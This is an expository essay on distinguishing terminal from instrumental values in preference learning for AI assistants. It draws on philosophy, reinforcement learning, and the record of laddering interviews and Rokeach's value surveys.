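# Separating terminal from instrumental values when learning human preferences

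## What makes a value terminal or instrumental

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something they want because of what they expect it to lead to. Philosophers also speak of ends and means, or of final and instrumental value, and the distinction is at least as old as Plato. It now matters in building AI systems that learn what people want from their choices, because a choice alone does not show which kind of value motivated it.

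Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, illustrate the difficulty of telling means from ends with the example of Alice, whose AI assistant learns her preferences by observing her choices. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them because she believes they are healthier. If she enjoys them, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she eats them for her health and would love ice cream, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Mistaking a means for an end, or an end for a means, is misclassification. If Alice eats vegetables only for her health, an assistant that treats them as an end would keep serving her meals she dislikes. It would do so even if nutritionists found that vegetables do nothing for health, although Alice herself would then stop eating them.

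### Where the chain of reasons stops

If you ask why someone wants a thing, and then why they want that, the answers usually form a chain. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), it is good to help people in need because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and that is good because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the only answer left is that it just is good. *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics* (Hardie, 1965) quotes Aristotle's argument that there must be such a point, because if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and our desire would be "empty and vain". This argument implies that every chain ends, but not that they all end in the same place, and a person may still be unable to tell when they have reached the end of theirs.

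An instrumental value matters only because it leads to a terminal one. If A is good only because it leads to B, B only because it leads to C, and so on to Z, then someone who finds a route to Z that skips some of the steps loses nothing. Finding such shortcuts is much of what makes an assistant useful, but also much of what makes it dangerous, because a shortcut can skip something the person values for its own sake.

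Some philosophers reject this picture. The pragmatist John Dewey held that an end in one context is a means in another, so it is a mistake to draw up a timeless list of ends. Monroe Beardsley went further and argued that nothing has value for its own sake, partly because we could never know that it had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a fair reply, that something could have such value without our knowing it. But this reply helps an engineer less than a philosopher, because the engineer needs to know whether it does. Dewey's point also matters in practice, because a person's ends may change and any classification of them may then be out of date.

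Most of this literature concerns what is good, but a system that learns preferences only has to find out what somebody wants. If a person wants revenge for its own sake, then revenge is one of that person's terminal values, whether or not revenge is good.

### Wanting for its own sake and being valuable in itself

Philosophers traditionally contrasted instrumental value with "intrinsic" value. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, Korsgaard (2012) argues that this contrast confuses two questions. One is whether people value a thing as an end or for the sake of something else. The other is whether its value comes from its own properties, such as being round, or from its relations to other things, such as being loved. Strictly, intrinsic value concerns only the second question, and its opposite is extrinsic value rather than instrumental value.

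Something can be valued for its own sake even if its value comes from its relation to other things. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Someone may value the pen for its own sake, though its value comes entirely from its history. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) state the general claim as "There are final values that are not intrinsic."

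The distinction between ends and means matters most for a learning system, but the source of a thing's value also matters. A collector who wants Lincoln's pen for its own sake will refuse a perfect copy. A system that described objects only by shape and material would predict that the collector would accept the copy, and it might wrongly infer from the refusal that the collector had some hidden further purpose.

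### Things people want both ways, and parts of an end

In book II of Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon sorts goods by why we want them. We want harmless pleasures only for themselves. Exercise, medical treatment and making money are laborious, and we put up with them for their rewards. We love understanding, sight and health both for themselves and for their consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives a more everyday example: a father who wants his child to do well both for the child's own sake and because he would lose sleep otherwise.

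A desire can be both terminal and instrumental. To want something terminally is to want it at least partly for its own sake, and when people call a desire "instrumental" without qualification, they normally mean that it is only instrumental. A method that must give each desire exactly one label will misclassify health, which people want both for itself and for its consequences, however good the data are. The method should instead report how much of the desire would remain without those consequences.

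Things that are part of an end, rather than a cause of it, also complicate the distinction. For someone who wants a good game of tennis, practicing the week before helps cause the good game, but playing well is part of it. Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, makes the same point about eudaimonia, Aristotle's word for a happy or flourishing life. Ackrill sees no conflict in its main ingredients being both ends in themselves and for the sake of eudaimonia, because eudaimonia consists of activities that are ends in themselves.

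The entry on desire describes a related kind of desire, the "realizer" desire, which is a desire for something that would count as an instance of what one wants. In its example, a drunken reveller wakes a sleeper, who wants to hold back from yelling. If the sleeper fears a rock through the window, holding back is a means of avoiding one. If the sleeper wants to be civil and tolerant, holding back is itself an instance of civility, whatever happens next. An observer on the street couldn't tell these motives apart from the silence alone, but unbreakable glass would remove only the frightened sleeper's reason for holding back.

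### The counterfactual test

In most of these cases, a value is terminal if the person would still want the thing when it no longer led to anything else, and instrumental if they would not.

Glaucon applies this kind of test to justice. Just people tend to have a good name, which brings them honours and gifts, so an observer cannot tell whether they want justice or its rewards. Glaucon therefore imagines a just man who must stay just until death despite a reputation for the greatest injustice. He also imagines a ring that removes the penalties for injustice by making its wearer invisible, and reports the common opinion that nobody who wore it would stay just. In the twentieth century G. E. Moore proposed a more drastic version, in which we judge whether a thing's existence would be good if it existed "in absolute isolation". This removes too much for the present purpose, because it would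 strip Lincoln's pen of its connection to Lincoln. The counterfactual test removes only what a thing leads to and keeps its history and surroundings.

Writing about Aristotle, Richardson (1992) discusses the claim that people would exercise virtue even if it brought no happiness. Richardson takes such counterfactuals to show more about how ends guide action than about where value comes from. That is enough for an assistant, which has to predict what the person would pursue.

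Suppose Alice becomes convinced that vegetables have no effect on her health. If she switches to ice cream, the vegetables were a means to health. If she keeps eating them, she may like them, but she may also eat them because they are cheap, or because she grows them and hates waste. Each of these last two reasons is another instrumental link, and an observer can test for it only after thinking of it. She may also keep eating them for a while out of habit, which looks from the outside very much like wanting them for their own sake. Her beliefs matter more than the facts here, because a link that has failed without her noticing will not change what she chooses.

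Whether a value counts as terminal can also depend on where one draws the line between an activity and its consequences. Marklund and colleagues count eating vegetables as an end if Alice simply enjoys them. A psychological hedonist, who holds that pleasure is the only thing anyone wants for its own sake, would call the eating a means to pleasure. The disagreement is partly about how finely to describe the end. Whoever applies the test has to settle that first, because otherwise two careful people can reach opposite results about the same meal.

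The test is hard to apply to health itself. Alice would have to imagine being healthy without a longer life, more energy or relief from pain, and it is doubtful whether what remains is health. The test is also hard to apply to playing well, because nobody can remove its contribution to the good game without changing the playing or the game.

The test gives the wrong answer in at least one kind of case. Korsgaard observes that people can treat a luxurious tool, such as a beautifully enamelled frying pan, as an end, but only as long as it stays useful. If the pan could no longer cook, its owner might well lose interest, so the test would class it as a mere means. Yet the same owner would probably refuse to swap it for a plain pan that cooked equally well. It therefore also helps to ask whether the person would accept a substitute that led to all the same things. If Alice cares only about health,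 she would gladly take a tablet with the same benefits.

### Reward and value

Reinforcement learning has exact terms for the distinction. In this branch of computer science, a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, and an *action* is something the agent can do there. The *dynamics* are the rules, usually probabilities, for how actions lead from one state to the next. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A *reward function* gives each state a number for how good it is in itself, and a *value function* gives it a number for the total reward to expect from that state onwards.

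The distinction is clear in chess. In Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), a winning position has a reward of 1, a losing position −1 and every other position 0. Keeping the queen earns no reward, but a position with the queen safe may still have a high value because it makes a win more likely.

Many tasks have no final move. For these Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward per step, and they measure the value of a state relative to the best average attainable, which they write as $r_*$. Without that subtraction the total could grow for ever. Their value function obeys the equation

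$$V_*(s) = r(s) - r_* + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, V_*(s')$$

where $P(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows state $s$ under the best policy. The term $r(s)$ is what the state is worth as an end. The sum is what it is worth as a means, through the states it leads to. Value therefore contains both, and reward only the worth as an end.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for Alice. Her dinner is a single choice, so ordinary totals are enough. Ice cream is worth 2 to her in either case and leads to nothing further.

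| | Alice eats for her health | Alice likes vegetables |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from eating vegetables | −1 | 4 |
| Later reward, through better health | 5 | 0 |
| Value of choosing vegetables | 4 | 4 |
| Value of choosing ice cream | 2 | 2 |
| Value of vegetables once the link to health is cut | −1 | 4 |

Both Alices choose vegetables by the same margin, so watching more of the same dinners would not distinguish them. Once the link is cut, the first Alice switches to ice cream and the second keeps choosing vegetables. This is a formal version of the counterfactual test, which changes the dynamics while holding the reward function fixed and checks which values change. A system that had mistaken the value of 4 for a reward would be right about the second Alice but badly wrong about the first. Marklund and colleagues call this mistake conflation of reward and value, and they prove that in some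 environments even a slight amount of it produces the worst possible behaviour.

The translation into rewards is imperfect, partly because adding up rewards step by step assumes that a stretch of life is worth the sum of its moments. Moore denied that a whole must be worth the sum of its parts. In his example, the consciousness of a beautiful object has great value, although the consciousness and the object have little separately. A good game of tennis may well be worth more than the sum of its moments too. One can repair the formalism by letting a state include the history that led up to it, but then someone has to decide which history counts. Van Roy raises the related difficulty that a person may be keeping track of quite different states from those in the engineer's model. A learning system then has to work out what the person is attaching rewards to as well as how large the rewards are.

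### What a reliable method would have to show

Alice's ends aren't written down anywhere, as the goal of chess is written in its rules. Her own account is evidence of her ends, but it can't settle what they are, because people sometimes confabulate, meaning they sincerely give a reason that did not produce their choice. A method for telling ends from means therefore has to be tested indirectly, since there are no known correct answers to compare its results with.

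A method for separating terminal from instrumental values should give stable answers. If Alice appears to want health for its own sake in a March interview, but only so that she can work in an April one, and nothing in her life has changed, then at least one interview got her ends wrong. But stability doesn't show that the answers are correct, since a person can tell the same mistaken story about themselves for decades. A real change in someone's ends would also look like a failure of the method.

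Different methods should also agree on whether Alice values health terminally or instrumentally. These could include an interview about her reasons, an analysis of what she buys, and a survey like that of the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who had people rank ready-made lists of terminal and instrumental values. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods are prone to different errors. Two questionnaires that both rely on Alice's view of herself can share an error, so agreement between them may add little.

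The most telling evidence that a method can separate terminal from instrumental values is that it correctly predicts what happens when a means stops leading to its end. The method first classifies a person's wants. Then, when the link fails or an experimenter breaks it, the wants labelled as means should fade while the ends persist. The method must also do better than labelling every want a means, which would be right 80% of the time if eight in ten of someone's wants are instrumental, but would reveal nothing about the person. A fair test must make sure the person believes the link is gone, then wait long enough for habits to wear off. Otherwise, it will mistake habitual means for ends.

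## Laddering interviews and their record

The most direct way to find out whether Alice wants vegetables for their own sake is to ask her why she eats them, and then why that reason matters to her. In a laddering interview, the interviewer starts from a concrete preference and keeps asking "Why is that important to you?" to find the values behind it. Marketing researchers have used laddering since the 1980s to study choices such as airlines, ski resorts and fish, so there is a long record to judge it by.

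### From therapy to marketing

Laddering began in clinical psychology. In 1955 the American psychologist George Kelly proposed that people make sense of the world through pairs of opposites, such as "tall" and "short", which Kelly called constructs. Kelly's student Dennis Hinkle wanted to reach a person's most abstract constructs. Hinkle's 1965 doctoral thesis described asking people which side of a contrast they preferred and why, treating the reason as a new contrast, and asking again. The interviewer stops when the participant has no further answer, according to Korenini's *Conducting Consistent Laddering Interviews Using CLAD* (2012). Hinkle's theory was more about meaning than ends. According to *Laddering* in The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology, it held that a construct gets its meaning from what it implies and what implies it, and that more abstract constructs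 are more likely to resist change.

Marketing researchers adapted laddering to find out why people buy things. *Discussing Laddering Application by the Means-End Chain Theory* (Veludo-de-Oliveira, Ikeda and Campomar, 2006) traces the adaptation to Jonathan Gutman, who in 1982 defined ends as "valued states of being such as happiness, security, and accomplishment". A means-end chain runs from an attribute of a product, through the consequences of using it, to a personal value. *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (Reynolds and Gutman, 1988) set out the procedure that later researchers treat as standard. The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology notes that the marketing researchers often cite Kelly but never Hinkle.

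An advertiser can use any association that many buyers share, whether or not it drives any individual buyer's purchase. An assistant acting for Alice needs more exact information because it has to know what she would still want if a link failed.

### One interview, rung by rung

The interview begins with differences between products. Reynolds and Gutman's running example is the wine cooler, a bottled drink of wine and fruit juice. The respondent sees the names of three brands and says how two of them are alike and different from the third, a technique from Kelly. The interviewer may also ask why the respondent prefers a favourite brand to the second favourite, or which product suits a particular occasion. Most people can name only ten to twelve differences. The interviewer picks out the important ones, asks which side of each difference the respondent prefers, and then asks why that preference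 matters, repeating the question with each answer. An interview typically takes 60 to 75 minutes. Roughly three quarters of respondents give two or three ladders, and the others give no more than one.

In one of the transcripts, a married respondent likes a wine cooler after work because of its full-bodied taste. When the interviewer asks why a satisfying drink is important, he says, "Because it is. I just enjoy it." The interviewer asks what he would drink if he had no cooler, and he says probably a light beer. So what is better about a cooler? Beer is hard to stop drinking, he explains, whereas coolers fill him up. If he keeps drinking he falls asleep early and misses the chance to talk to his wife once the children are in bed, and those talks keep their family life going. Reynolds and Gutman write this up as a ladder:

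full-bodied taste, less alcohol → filled up, easy to stop → drink less alcohol → don't fall asleep → able to talk to my wife → good family life

The climb ends there because "good family life" counts as a value.

Yet the respondent had already given an answer that sounds like the end of a chain. If Alice eats vegetables because she likes them, she too has nothing to add to "I just enjoy it." Reynolds and Gutman treat such answers as obstacles for the interviewer to get past. In their view, people often haven't thought about their reasons before and discover them by imagining going without the thing. That may be true of this respondent, but the interviewer also changed the question from why he drinks coolers to why he drinks them instead of beer. Family life may explain why he chooses coolers over beer, and enjoyment may explain why he has a drink at all, but enjoyment does not appear on the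 finished ladder.

### From ladders to a map

Researchers then combine the ladders of many people. They sort the answers into attributes, consequences and values, and give a single code to answers that mean roughly the same thing. In the wine cooler example, not being too drunk, not being too tired, not being numb and not saying dumb things all get the code "avoid negatives of alcohol". If each had its own code, probably none would have come up often enough to be kept in the later steps.

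The researchers then count how often each code led to each other code and record the counts in an implication matrix, a square table with every code along both sides. Each cell holds the number of times the code in the row led to the code in the column. A link is direct if one answer came straight after the other, and indirect if there were other answers in between. The researchers choose a cut-off, which is the smallest count they will keep, and draw the remaining links as a hierarchical value map, a diagram with attributes at the bottom and values at the top. With 50 to 60 respondents, Reynolds and Gutman suggest trying several cut-offs, usually between 3 and 5, and choosing the map that seems most informative and stable. In an early critique of the technique, *Measuring subjective meaning structures by the laddering method* (1995), Klaus and Suzanne Grunert objected that no statistical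 criterion exists for making this choice.

An invented example shows how much depends on it. Ten people say why they choose vegetables at dinner, and each gives one ladder.

| Ladder | People |
|---|---|
| vegetables → health → energy → family | 3 |
| vegetables → health → energy → accomplishment | 2 |
| vegetables → health → long life | 2 |
| vegetables → health | 1 |
| vegetables → lower food bill → security | 2 |

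Eight people link vegetables to health, five link health to energy and three link energy to family. Two people make each of the remaining links.

| Cut-off | What appears at the top of the map |
|---|---|
| 2 | Family, accomplishment, long life and security |
| 3 | Family |
| 4 or 5 | Energy |
| 6 to 8 | Health |

The ten people's answers are the same at both cut-offs, but health is a means to family life at a cut-off of 3 and looks like an end at a cut-off of 6, although only one person actually stopped there. People tend to agree about the first steps and differ more higher up, so a strict cut-off removes the tops of the chains. The chains on the map then end where respondents stopped agreeing, which is easy to mistake for the point where they had no further reasons.

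The top value can also depend on whether researchers count mentions or people. Suppose one of the two people who mentioned accomplishment also explains eating smaller portions and skipping wine, and both explanations lead through health and energy to accomplishment. If the researchers count mentions, the link from energy to accomplishment rises from two to four, and one person's extra answers make accomplishment the whole group's only apparent top value at a cut-off of 4. If they count people, the link stays at two, and family is still the top value at a cut-off of 3.

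In real data too, the way links are counted can change which values appear on the map. Kilwinger and van Dam (2021), in *Methodological considerations on the means-end chain analysis revisited*, report interviews with 31 Ugandan banana farmers about where to get planting material. The farmers compared nine sources, from a laboratory to a neighbour, and gave an average of 16 ladders each. Coding produced 88 different answers and 420 different direct links, 60% of which were each made by only one farmer. The researchers then drew two maps of nearly equal size. One counted how many times each link was mentioned, with a cut-off of 6, and had 53 links. The other counted how many farmers mentioned each link, with a cut-off of 4, and had 51. The first map included 15 of the 25 personal values the farmers had mentioned, and the second included only 6. Counting farmers with a cut-off of 6 left 24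 links, and some chains ended at a consequence without reaching a value.

Readers of published studies often can't correct for this. Kilwinger and van Dam found that one popular program counts people, another counts mentions and a third offers both, but the vast majority of papers don't say which rule they used. The researchers recommend counting mentions to learn why people value a product and counting people to learn how they evaluate it.

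Coding has similar effects. Some of the Ugandan farmers preferred traditional banana varieties for their taste and long life, and others preferred improved varieties for their big bunches. Merging the two preferences into one code, "cultivar type", removed those reasons from the map. It also added links to disease resistance and to suitability for the local environment, which had been too rare to show before.

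Finally, a map can contain chains that nobody gave. If some people link A to B and others link B to C, the map shows a path from A to C. Reynolds and Gutman acknowledge this, and their own example includes a path from "crisp" up to self-esteem, though no ladder in the data contained both. Veludo-de-Oliveira and colleagues advise interviewing people who are similar to one another, which makes such chains less likely to mislead.

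An assistant that serves only Alice could avoid most of these problems by using her own ladders and drawing no map. But it would lose the one safeguard a map provides, which is repetition across people. If only one farmer mentioned a link, it may be a real peculiarity of that farmer or something said to fill a pause, and there is no way to tell which from a single interview.

### Free talk, questionnaires and grids

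Grunert and Grunert distinguished two kinds of laddering. In soft laddering, the respondent talks freely and the researcher reconstructs the ladders afterwards. In hard laddering, the respondent must finish one ladder at a time, often on a questionnaire, with each answer more abstract than the last. In 1998, Frenkel ter Hofstede and colleagues introduced a third approach, the association pattern technique. They gave respondents printed grids with, for example, attributes along one side and consequences along the other, and respondents marked the links they agreed with.

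| | Soft laddering | Hard laddering | Association pattern technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the answers | Respondent | Respondent, in a fixed format | Researcher, from earlier interviews |
| Number of people | Small | Larger | Large surveys |
| Can a respondent branch off or go back? | Yes | No | No |
| Can a respondent add an end? | Yes, but the researcher may rename it | Yes | No |

According to the *User guide to means-end chain analysis* from RTB, a research programme on roots, tubers and bananas, a soft laddering study needs about 40 interviews, while hard laddering suits larger samples but captures fewer of the respondents' own categories. The grid costs even less per respondent, but it can only test links that the researchers thought of beforehand.

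Soft and hard laddering also tend to differ in what counts as the top of a ladder. McDonald, Thyne and McMorland (2008), in *Means-End Theory in Tourism Research*, point out that a hard ladder is complete when the respondent runs out of answers, so its last rung is in the respondent's own words. In soft laddering, the researcher sometimes infers the end value from the transcript and names it from a published list such as Rokeach's. This can exclude people whose values aren't on the list. In a study of visitors to heritage attractions in Scotland, 41 interviews yielded only 30 ladders, and McDonald and her co-authors ask whether the other visitors were expressing values that the lists lack. Rokeach had admitted that the choice of values for the original list was "an intuitive one".

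Stock values let researchers compare tourists in different places and exclude chains that stop too early. One study of tennis racquets recorded "play my best" as a value, and McDonald and colleagues object that this is a personal goal, not a terminal value in Rokeach's sense of an enduring belief about how to live. But a player may want to play well for its own sake. Replacing that answer with "accomplishment" then turns an end into a means to an abstraction the player never mentioned. Whoever draws up the list of stock values therefore decides in advance what can count as a terminal value.

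### Whether the links form a hierarchy

A ladder ends in a terminal value only if its links run one way. If Alice wants health in order to work and work in order to stay healthy, the interviewer can go round in a circle indefinitely. Ordinary laddering is a poor test of whether links run one way, because the interviewer only asks what each value is a means to. van Rekom and Wierenga (2002) therefore asked about both directions in *Means-End Relations*.

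The researchers first laddered 20 Dutch students about their choice of a future employer. From these interviews they took the eleven answers that came up most often as ends, such as feeling fine, being motivated and getting far in one's career. They then sent a questionnaire to a thousand students, and 136 completed the relevant part, which covered all 55 pairs of answers. For each pair, the students marked whether the first was a means to the second and, elsewhere in the grid, whether the second was a means to the first.

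Write $X_{ij} = 1$ if a student agrees that $i$ is a means to $j$, and $X_{ij} = 0$ if not. The researchers estimated for each student a number $\rho$, defined by

$$e^{\rho} = \frac{P(X_{ij}=1 \mid X_{ji}=1)\,/\,P(X_{ij}=0 \mid X_{ji}=1)}{P(X_{ij}=1 \mid X_{ji}=0)\,/\,P(X_{ij}=0 \mid X_{ji}=0)}$$

A yes in one direction multiplies the odds of a yes in the other by $e^{\rho}$. In a hierarchy, a yes one way should make a yes the other way less likely, so $\rho$ should be negative. The average $\rho$ was 1.20, so a yes in one direction multiplied the odds of a yes in the other by about 3.3. For example, 96% of students agreed that being motivated is a means to performing properly, and 94% agreed with the reverse.

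Some people agree with everything, which would also produce links in both directions. To allow for this, the researchers simulated 10,000 random grids for each student, keeping the number of yeses in every row and column the same as in that student's real answers. Two-way links were still more common than chance would explain (p = 0.001), but only 56% of the 126 students with a usable estimate leaned towards them, while 36% leaned towards one-way links. A second study, with 146 employees of a Dutch software house, gave the same overall result on all three of its shorter questionnaires. The journal version, *On the hierarchical nature of means-end relationships in laddering data* (van Rekom and Wierenga, 2007), concludes that researchers need to test for a hierarchy before drawing one.

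Earlier laddering data also contained loops. Van Rekom and Wierenga cite a 1995 weight-loss study by Pieters, Baumgartner and Allen, in which physical appearance led to self-esteem almost as often as self-esteem led to physical appearance. The study also contained a loop through self-esteem, confidence and achievement.

Defenders of laddering blame the way some of these studies collected their data. Phillips and Reynolds (2009), in *A hard look at hard laddering*, compared published studies of the hierarchy and reclassified their codes. They argue that the conflicting results appear to come from breaking the assumptions of the original method, as some hard laddering does. This is a reasonable objection to the Dutch questionnaire, to a degree. Its eleven items were all fairly general goals, with no concrete attributes among them, and links from an attribute up to a value might still run one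 way. The objection is harder to apply to Kilwinger and van Dam's farmers, who gave soft interviews. Some of them saw expanding the farm as a value that money served, while others saw it as a way to make more money or to have enough food. Kilwinger and van Dam attribute this to the nature of farming, where people reinvest part of their profits. That seems right, and it means that money and expansion served each other in the farmers' lives as well as in their interview answers.

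People whose answers form a loop may still have terminal values. Motivation and performance do improve each other. In reinforcement learning terms, the dynamics can be circular while only one or several points in the circle carry reward. Someone may exercise to sleep well and sleep well to exercise, but care about only one of them for its own sake. A laddering interview can't identify which one, because the top rung depends on where in the circle the interviewer started and when they stopped asking questions.

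van Rekom and Wierenga suggest looking at how well connected an answer is instead of how high it stands. In the student data, an answer's height on the map had practically no correlation with how important the students rated it (−0.09), whereas its number of connections had a strong one (0.74). Importance, however, is a different thing from being an end. Money is important to most people and connects to almost everything they want, and for most of them it is a means.

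### Why the questions stop

In Hinkle's version, the interviewer stops when the person has no answer. Other researchers keep asking until the respondent names a personal value. Reynolds and Gutman also advise moving on from an unproductive ladder, since time is limited. None of these rules lets the interviewer tell whether a person has reached a terminal value or is tired, embarrassed or unable to find the words. A philosopher's final answer about a terminal value, that it just is good, would sound to an interviewer much like a refusal to think.

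Pressure to continue causes the opposite error. Veludo-de-Oliveira and colleagues report Grunert and Grunert's worry that people who know little about a product will make up new associations when an interviewer encourages them to climb. People who know a lot have a different problem, because their knowledge doesn't fit into a single chain. Van Rekom and Wierenga conjecture that an interview probably drifts towards whichever idea has the most connections in the person's mind, and that any further "why" then leads away from it. If so, the interviewer influences the answers on the highest rungs most.

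Reynolds and Gutman reply that a skilled interviewer can get past surface reasons. They want the interviewer to seem interested but neutral, to tell people there are no wrong answers, and to rephrase the question when somebody gets stuck. Grunert and Grunert partly agree. They think interviewers can affect the conversation without supplying people's answers, and they see more danger in the later coding of those answers.

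Reynolds and Gutman's own transcripts are less reassuring. In one, a respondent says there is no benefit to the bubbles in a wine cooler and no particular reason to like them. After the interviewer stays silent, the respondent decides that bubbles are refreshing, and the ladder eventually reaches accomplishment by way of a reward for mowing the lawn. Another respondent drinks coolers at a friend's house "just because they have them". When the interviewer asks why the friends serve them, the respondent guesses that they want to impress people, probably for their self-esteem. The ladder therefore ends in a guess about the friends' self-esteem rather than the respondent's own value. To loosen up a respondent, the most dangerous option Reynolds and Gutman mention is for the interviewer to reveal a personal fact, "typically fabricated".

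Respondents can also wander off the subject. In one of Korenini's examples, someone explaining why the weight of ski equipment matters starts talking about the weather up north. The weather still fits an interview about winter sports, but it isn't a reason to want light skis, and a careless interviewer may build the rest of the ladder on it. Korenini also notes that relevant reasons may never come up, because the interviewer builds ladders only from the few contrasts the person happened to mention first. For example, a ladder about safe driving could rest entirely on checking the mirror.

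Kilwinger and van Dam consider why people leave values out of their answers. In their hypothetical example, one group of farmers says that using less pesticide saves money and is better for health, while another group mentions only the money. The second group may care less about health, may care just as much but not know that pesticides can harm them, or may be organic farmers who never think about pesticides. The example is not a finding from the Ugandan interviews, but it shows a serious gap in what an interviewer can infer from silence. If the farmers don't know about the harm, they have the same end as the first group and lack only a belief about what leads to it. They would want less pesticide for the sake of their health if they learned of the harm, so a system that assumed they didn't care about health would give them bad advice.

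Korenini's remedy is to check the answers against one another during the interview. A respondent might say that wealth leads to expensive clothes, then describe a wealthy acquaintance who dresses cheaply. A computer program flags the mismatch and the interviewer asks about it. Perhaps the acquaintance is stingy, in which case stinginess belongs in the network too. This should catch misunderstandings and missing reasons. But Korenini's network allows no loops, so it cannot represent the two-way links that the Dutch students reported. A respondent can also give consistent reasons that had no part in the choice.

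Reynolds and Gutman describe a check that relies less on people's beliefs about themselves. Respondents judge how much their preference differs between pairs of brands, and separately rate how well each brand delivers every rung of their ladder. A statistical analysis then identifies which rung best matches the preferences. People were "not particularly good" at recognising which rung this was, or even whether it was an attribute, a consequence or a value. Reynolds and Gutman took this as a reason to distrust ordinary rating surveys, but it is equally a reason to be careful with the explanations people give in a ladder.

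Stability is the most basic requirement, but neither the Ugandan nor the Dutch researchers interviewed the same people twice to see whether the same values appeared at the top of their ladders. They also did not follow anyone after a link in the ladder had failed. Phillips and Reynolds, who defend the method, write that both hard and soft laddering still need more validation.

### The last rung and the counterfactual test

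Standard laddering never applies the counterfactual test. The closest it comes is what Reynolds and Gutman call negative laddering. In one example, a respondent always buys 12-ounce bottles "out of habit", and the interviewer asks why not 16. The respondent explains that the bigger bottle gets warm before it is finished and the rest goes down the drain, which wastes money from a family budget the respondent is responsible for.

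In negative laddering, the interviewer asks what a person would lose by giving something up, whereas in the counterfactual test the person imagines keeping it without what it leads to. Alice may love vegetables and also believe they are healthy. If asked to imagine giving them up, she could truthfully reply that her health would suffer, but she would say the same if she disliked vegetables and ate them only for her health. Her answers would distinguish the two cases only if she imagined still eating vegetables without the health benefit.

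The omission affects the middle of a ladder as much as the top, because something recorded only as a means may also be something the person wants as an end. In the interview about drinking after work, "able to talk to my wife" counts as a consequence and "good family life" as the value. The respondent would probably still want to talk to his wife if it did nothing for family life, though that case is hard to imagine because talking together is part of a good family life. In another of Reynolds and Gutman's examples, a snack eater's ladder climbs from strongly flavoured chips, through eating less and a better figure, to self-esteem. She might want the better figure even if it didn't raise her self-esteem.

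The test is harder to apply to the last rung. The respondent has named nothing above it, so the interviewer has to guess at a link to remove. Self-esteem might matter to the snack eater because it makes her more confident at work, but nobody will ask about that unless they think of it. The last rung is therefore a rather weak candidate for a terminal value, since it may be only the furthest reason the person could put into words at the time.

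Laddering provides better evidence about links than about ends. A ladder lists what a person thinks leads to what, and an interviewer can ask about each link or an experimenter can try to break it. An interviewer could also go back down the ladder and ask at each rung whether the respondent would still want that thing if it no longer led to the one above. This would take a few more minutes and might identify ends partway up the ladder. The answers would still be people's predictions about themselves, which can only be checked by seeing what people do when a link actually fails.

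## Surveys and theories of goal hierarchies

In a laddering interview, people name ends in their own words, and the researcher then has to decide which answers mean the same thing. A survey avoids this by giving everyone the same list of values, so researchers can test whether thousands of people in many countries treat terminal and instrumental values differently.

### Rokeach's two lists

Milton Rokeach published the best-known survey of terminal and instrumental values in *The Nature of Human Values* (1973). It lists 18 terminal values, which are states of existence such as happiness, freedom and a comfortable life, and 18 instrumental values, which are ways of behaving such as honesty, politeness and ambition. Respondents rank the two sets separately, by how important the values are as guiding principles in their lives. A respondent who ranks freedom first in one set and honesty first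 in the other is never asked which matters more.

The survey also doesn't record which instrumental values serve which terminal ones. According to *Testing the Relative Comprehensiveness of Schwartz's Ten Value Types* (de Wet, Wetzelhütter and colleagues, 2022), Rokeach held that instrumental values help people reach end-states, but that no instrumental value belongs to any particular terminal one. If Alice ranks both ambition and a comfortable life highly, she may value ambition as a means to comfort, as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

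Rokeach labelled a value terminal if it names a state and instrumental if it names a way of behaving, and each value has the same label for everyone who takes the survey. These labels fit the distinction between ends and means rather badly. One person may want to be honest for its own sake, even when a lie would serve all their other goals, while another may want a comfortable life only because it leaves time to paint.

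Rokeach's student Charles Hollen tested whether people give the same rankings twice. For *The Stability of Values and Value Systems* (Hollen, 1967), he had more than 400 students at Michigan State University rank early versions of the lists, with twelve values each, and rank them again seven weeks later. A correlation of 1 would mean that a student gave exactly the same order both times. The median was 0.65 for both lists in the first version. In a second version, with a short explanation beside each value, it was 0.69 for the terminal list and 0.62 for the instrumental one. Hollen calculated that a person who moved every one of the twelve values by three places would still score 0.62, so these figures show less stability than they may suggest.

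The top and bottom of the rankings were much steadier than the middle. The terminal value that a student first ranked highest typically moved by about half a place, while those in the middle moved by two places or more. Hollen attributed most of the instability to the ranking scales rather than to changes in the students. A system could perhaps use such a survey to identify Alice's most important value, but not to order those in the middle.

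People also read the same words differently. Gibbins and Walker (1993), in *Multiple interpretations of the rokeach value survey*, offered 71 people several interpretations of each terminal value and asked which they had in mind while completing the survey. All but one of the 18 values had more than one dimension of meaning, so two people who both rank freedom first may want different things.

### Whether people treat the two lists differently

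If people treat end-states and ways of behaving as different kinds of value, the difference should show up in the correlations between their survey answers. Early results conflicted. Feather and Peay (1975), in *The structure of terminal and instrumental values*, analysed rankings by students at two Australian institutions and found no tight groupings among the 36 values. But *The Factorial Validity of a Modified Rokeach Value Survey*, which used ratings instead of ranks, reports two distinct categories of value among students, parents, businessmen and the general public.

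Shalom Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky then asked 455 people in Israel and 331 in Germany to rate all 36 values. They used smallest space analysis, which plots each value as a point on a map and places two values close together if people who rate one highly also tend to rate the other highly. *Toward A Universal Psychological Structure of Human Values* (1987) reports that terminal and instrumental values fell into separate regions in both countries. *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values* (1990) reports the same separation in samples from Australia, Finland, Hong Kong, Spain and the United States.

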